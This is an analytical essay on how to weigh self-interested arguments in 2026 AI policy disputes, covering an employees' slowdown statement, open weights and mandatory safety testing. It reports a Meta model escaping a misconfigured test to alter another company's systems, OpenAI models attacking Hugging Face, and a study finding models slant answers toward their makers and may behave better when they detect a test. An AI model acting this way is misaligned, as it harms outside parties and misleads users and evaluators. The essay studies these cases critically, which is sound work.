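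An outsider can check for double standards by imagining a rival making the same argument. Suppose Moonshot had secretly given Anthropic's engineers worse answers because it considered its own safeguards better than theirs. Anthropic would probably have objected, although it had a similar reason for the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5.

This check fails if the imagined rival has the same interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI wanted testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, evidently finds the case for testing persuasive, but both companies could afford the tests more easily than a start-up could. The check works better with a rival who would lose from the policy. Rivals can also differ in ways that matter,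 since a company with excellent security may reasonably ask to hold a dangerous model that a careless company should not have.

### What the employees' statement shows about insiders

Agreement among people with different interests is useful because no single interest can explain it. But people can support the same rule for incompatible reasons, as bootleggers and Baptists do, or support a statement because it commits them to very little. *Pacing the Frontier* has both problems. In this July 2026 statement, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison wrote about it on 2 August.

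The signatories' interests conflict. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, and Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". A coordinated slowdown could also protect those shares by keeping competitors from catching up. They would also suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. An outsider therefore can't tell from these interests alone whether signing was to the signatories' advantage.

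The early copy of the list that the user akrolsmir posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter withheld their names, so they can't have signed for personal publicity. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may have hired more people who worry about AI, or its staff may have felt freer to sign something their chief executive had signed. It is hard to draw conclusions from the 96% of employees in that estimate who hadn't signed, because nobody knows how many of them had refused.

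Seventy signatories added public comments, which show that they agree on little beyond the request itself. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was making catastrophic risks more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI too much. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one.

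Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, who found it striking that such bitter rivals had agreed. The organisers won this broad support partly by wording the statement cautiously. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the employees were "softpedaling" the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their staff could sign it without defying anyone.

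The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders fear automated AI research could advance too fast for humans to control. It offers little support for any particular way of slowing down, including the one Amodei proposed in September.

An insider who resigns in protest gives up more than one who signs a statement. Ashley Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a departing Anthropic researcher had alarmed members of Congress by saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. The resignation makes the researcher's account of colleagues' beliefs more credible, but those colleagues could still be wrong, and they may have taken the job because they held this belief.

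### Whether the remedy fits the risk

An interested party can use a real danger as an excuse for an excessive rule. If the rule mostly restricts people who don't cause the harm, that is a sign it has another purpose. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people who misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would mostly affect customers who posed no danger, and American developers would gain those customers.

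However, a rule may have to be broad when nobody knows exactly where the danger lies and the damage would be permanent. Interested parties can also ask for too little oversight. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaigners that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but he does not think this means developers who publish their weights should escape the review.

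### Gold's call to open the weights

A proponent who cares about the stated aim should be willing to consider other ways of reaching it, including ones that would hurt them. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) put Amodei to this test in *An open letter to Dario* on 12 September, the day *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared. Gold wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. They could still keep internal and research models private.

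Gold believes that every other kind of regulation Amodei has asked for will end in regulatory capture, because only the frontier companies understand the technical details well enough to help write the rules. Gold also expects each accident to add another rule, so that only large companies will be able to afford the lawyers. Gold thinks compulsory open release would be simple by comparison, but doesn't explain in detail how it would slow frontier development. Presumably, a company that had spent billions on training a model would have to compete with anyone who could download it, so it would earn less and have less reason to train the next one.

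Gold considers Amodei sincere and asks him to support the law as a "real sacrifice". The law would certainly be a sacrifice for Anthropic, but it would not clearly serve Amodei's aim, which is to slow down so that safety work can keep up and dangerous abilities don't reach people who would misuse them. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard. Under Gold's law, a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would be released to everyone on the day it went on sale.

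A company could also avoid the law by keeping its best model for internal use, since internal models are exempt. It could use the model to write software or do research, and sell the results. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a similar worry in his comment on the employees' statement, warning that rules covering only public models might push the most advanced abilities into private systems that few people can use or inspect. The exemption is an obvious loophole, despite Gold's claim that there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

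Amodei could therefore reject the proposal for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's revenue. Suppose a sincere developer would refuse it 95% of the time and an insincere one would always refuse. A listener who was initially 50% confident that the developer was sincere should lower that to about 49% after a refusal.

A more informative test would keep the safety benefit the same but make the developer pay for it. Liability for harm is closer to this, because it costs a developer money without giving anyone a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, saying it would give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders would have much better reason to suspect a developer that resisted liability and every other costly alternative, without explaining how they would make people less safe, than one that refused to publish its weights.

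### Evidence that would change a proponent's mind

People who hold a view because of evidence can usually describe evidence that would make them give it up. Someone who can't may be defending a conclusion they would keep regardless. It is best to ask what that evidence would be before any results arrive, since a bad result is easy to explain away afterward.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander expects criminals to cause serious damage with open-weight models and governments to restrict the models afterwards. He admits that defenders might manage without restrictions, though this would shock him. Amodei has been less specific. He wants testing to settle whether open models pose a greater risk, but he has not said which results would convince him that they don't.

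An advocate can pass this check dishonestly by naming evidence that will never arrive, or that will arrive too late to be useful. For example, someone might agree to support limits on biology models only after a pandemic, when the limits could no longer prevent it. A person may also hold a position for moral reasons that no experiment could change. Alexander thinks open weights could determine whether people own their AI or depend on a company for it, and someone who valued that independence enough might accept more crime to keep it.

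### Critics, investors, evaluators and campaigners

People who accuse AI companies of self-interest have interests too. Gold builds AI infrastructure for a living, and free frontier models might be good for that business. Readers should be told this, just as they would be told about Anthropic's revenue, though it doesn't weaken his argument about who writes the rules.

Academics may look more neutral than they are. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says that academics support open models because their research, including his own, depends on them. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, discloses that job and avoids discussing Google. He adds that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company asked OpenAI for $100 million, which looked to him like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. Hugging Face could still be describing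 the attack accurately, even if it was trying to profit from it.

Investors often hold shares in companies on one side of a dispute. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, signed the open-weights letter, and many start-ups would benefit from cheap models. Evaluators would gain work and influence if testing became compulsory. Rivals have a reason to find flaws in each other's proposals, so their criticism is valuable even though they may keep quiet about flaws in their own.

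Campaigners may not earn much from winning, but they have causes, donors and reputations to protect. They also choose which issues to fight over, so their silence can be tactical. Alexander describes himself as neutral on restricting open weights, partly because fighting for a ban would use up political goodwill that he would rather save for addressing the danger of an AI takeover. He says most AI safety groups have stayed out of the argument over open weights, and an outsider would be mistaken to conclude from their silence that they consider open weights safe.

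### Mandatory safety testing before release

Anthropic, which already tests its own models, wants the law to require such tests of every sufficiently capable model. Leaving aside who makes it, the argument is roughly this. A developer collects the revenue from a new model, but other people bear most of the harm if the model helps someone build a weapon. The developer therefore has too little reason to look for dangers, and some of the harm would be permanent. Testers can measure at least some dangerous abilities in advance. So an independent party should test powerful models before they are released to the public.

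Readers can assess each of these premises without trusting Anthropic. Economists use the same reasoning about pollution, and government testers have measured the hacking ability of models from several companies. The argument would be just as persuasive if Moonshot made it, though Moonshot would find some of the tests harder to pass.

Support also comes from people who don't sell models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced a plan by two Democrats and a Republican for outside checks on frontier developers. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a September letter asking Senate leaders for compulsory independent evaluations. Encode AI signed the letter and had also helped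 to organise the employees' statement, so an outsider shouldn't count the two as fully separate. But Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies have little to gain from protecting Anthropic's market share.

The best objection is that testing may not work well enough. A model can pass and still be dangerous, and a pass may make people careless. Testing can also cause accidents. MacCarthy recounts that an outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, which let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. These problems are good reasons to improve the tests and contain them properly, but not to let each developer decide alone whether to test at all.

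The details of Anthropic's leaked draft bill are a separate question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises them. Other proposals differ from the bill on several points.

| Question | Anthropic's October draft | An alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Federal testers |
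| When? | Periodically | Before a developer uses a model internally, and again before release |
| When can the government block a model? | When a judge agrees that it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When it poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Can states go further? | Not on some matters, including third-party evaluation | Yes |

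The payment rule is the weakest part. It would bar developers from making payment depend on the results, but an evaluator would still want to be rehired. Suppose a contract is worth $5 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.5 million, even though the developer has followed the law.

The government could remove this pressure by charging every covered developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework goes further by giving the government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Either arrangement would serve Anthropic's stated aim but reduce its control over who examines it. Anthropic could object in good faith that officials lack the skills or might leak its secrets, but it would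 have to explain why the government couldn't hire the same experts.

Testing also needs to happen earlier. A test just before public release would not have covered the internal OpenAI prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face. In its letter, ARI asks for evaluations before internal use as well.

The limited power to block models is easier to defend. It suits Anthropic, because a judge would seldom find that a new model posed an imminent risk of killing 50 people, and a model that might help someone make a weapon a year later could well avoid being blocked. But the company has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, because officials imposed the June ban on its models in a hurried series of phone calls. Jacobs and her colleagues, who have no models to sell, also want to limit the emergency power to immediate dangers, which makes it less likely that this restriction is simply a favour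 to developers.

Anthropic's proposal could also cover too few developers, because it would exempt those below certain levels of computing power and of revenue or research spending. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that training a dangerous model may become cheaper and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities might eventually make more sense. Until lawmakers add such a threshold, a small company could train a dangerous model without having to submit it to anyone.

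Open-weight models raise a further difficulty, because users can remove the safeguards that the testers saw. MacCarthy correctly replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can notice an attempt and cut off the customer. Testers should therefore examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy would ban models that failed, and he thinks that Hugging Face and the large cloud companies could enforce much of the ban by refusing to host them. That would stop casual users but not a determined group that already had a copy.

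Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also considering an override of state laws, alongside a power to block unsafe models. Jacobs and ARI want states to be free to set stricter rules, and Amodei has since moved closer to their view.

Any testing law should also specify how to tell whether it has failed. The government could record what evaluators find that developers had missed, and whether models that passed went on to cause the kinds of harm the tests were meant to predict. If evaluators found almost nothing new over several years, or if models that passed did as much damage as untested models, lawmakers would have good reason to replace the tests.

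The argument for mandatory testing is strong enough to accept, whoever proposes it. But Anthropic's October draft is not a good enough way to implement such testing, mainly because developers could pay their own evaluators and models might already be in use before they were tested.

### Asking an AI system for help

Many people will ask a chatbot to assess arguments like these, and the company that made the chatbot may be a party to the dispute. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The 25 prompts included requests for a summary, advice on whether to boycott the company, and an opinion on whether the author was biased. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness.

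A model might seem to favor its maker only because its answers are favorable to every company, or because the stories about its maker are mild. Finke and Casper adjusted for both. In an invented example, Grok's answers average 3.4 for stories about its maker, xAI, and 3.0 for other stories, while other companies' models average 2.8 and 3.0. Grok's answers are 0.4 points more favorable to xAI than to other companies, while the other models' answers are 0.2 points less favorable, so Grok's partiality is about 0.6 points. Finke and Casper divide this figure by the maximum of 4 points, which gives 0.15.

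| Maker of the models | Estimated partiality | Clear evidence of bias? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

The effect is small enough that a user would rarely notice it in one conversation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were less than a fifth of a point more favorable to their makers on the five-point scale. But the same slant repeated across millions of conversations could affect what the public believes.

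Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment, so they could not search the results for whichever comparison looked worst. They also found no sign that the models doing the scoring favoured their own makers. This matters because they thank Nathan Calvin, one of Anthropic's public critics, for ideas and feedback, and readers might otherwise wonder whether his views influenced the result.

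The cause remains unknown. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident (for instance, by training them on its employees' writing), or the models might have developed the tendency without anyone intending it. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation, and Finke and Casper see a tension between the two. Two of the Claude models sometimes warned users that Anthropic had made them, and no other company's models gave a similar warning about their own developer. Yet a keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models expressed doubt about whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies.

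At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. The experiment covered bad news about companies rather than policy proposals, and it included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its figures may therefore not apply to a question about export controls or open weights.

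Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers working on politically sensitive topics to use models from more than one company or to use no models. For a dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia, that means including a model from a company with little at stake, if there is one. A user can also ask a model to assess a proposal with the companies' names removed, then ask again in a new conversation with the names swapped. If the assessment changes with the names, the user has found a bias but still doesn't know which answer is right.
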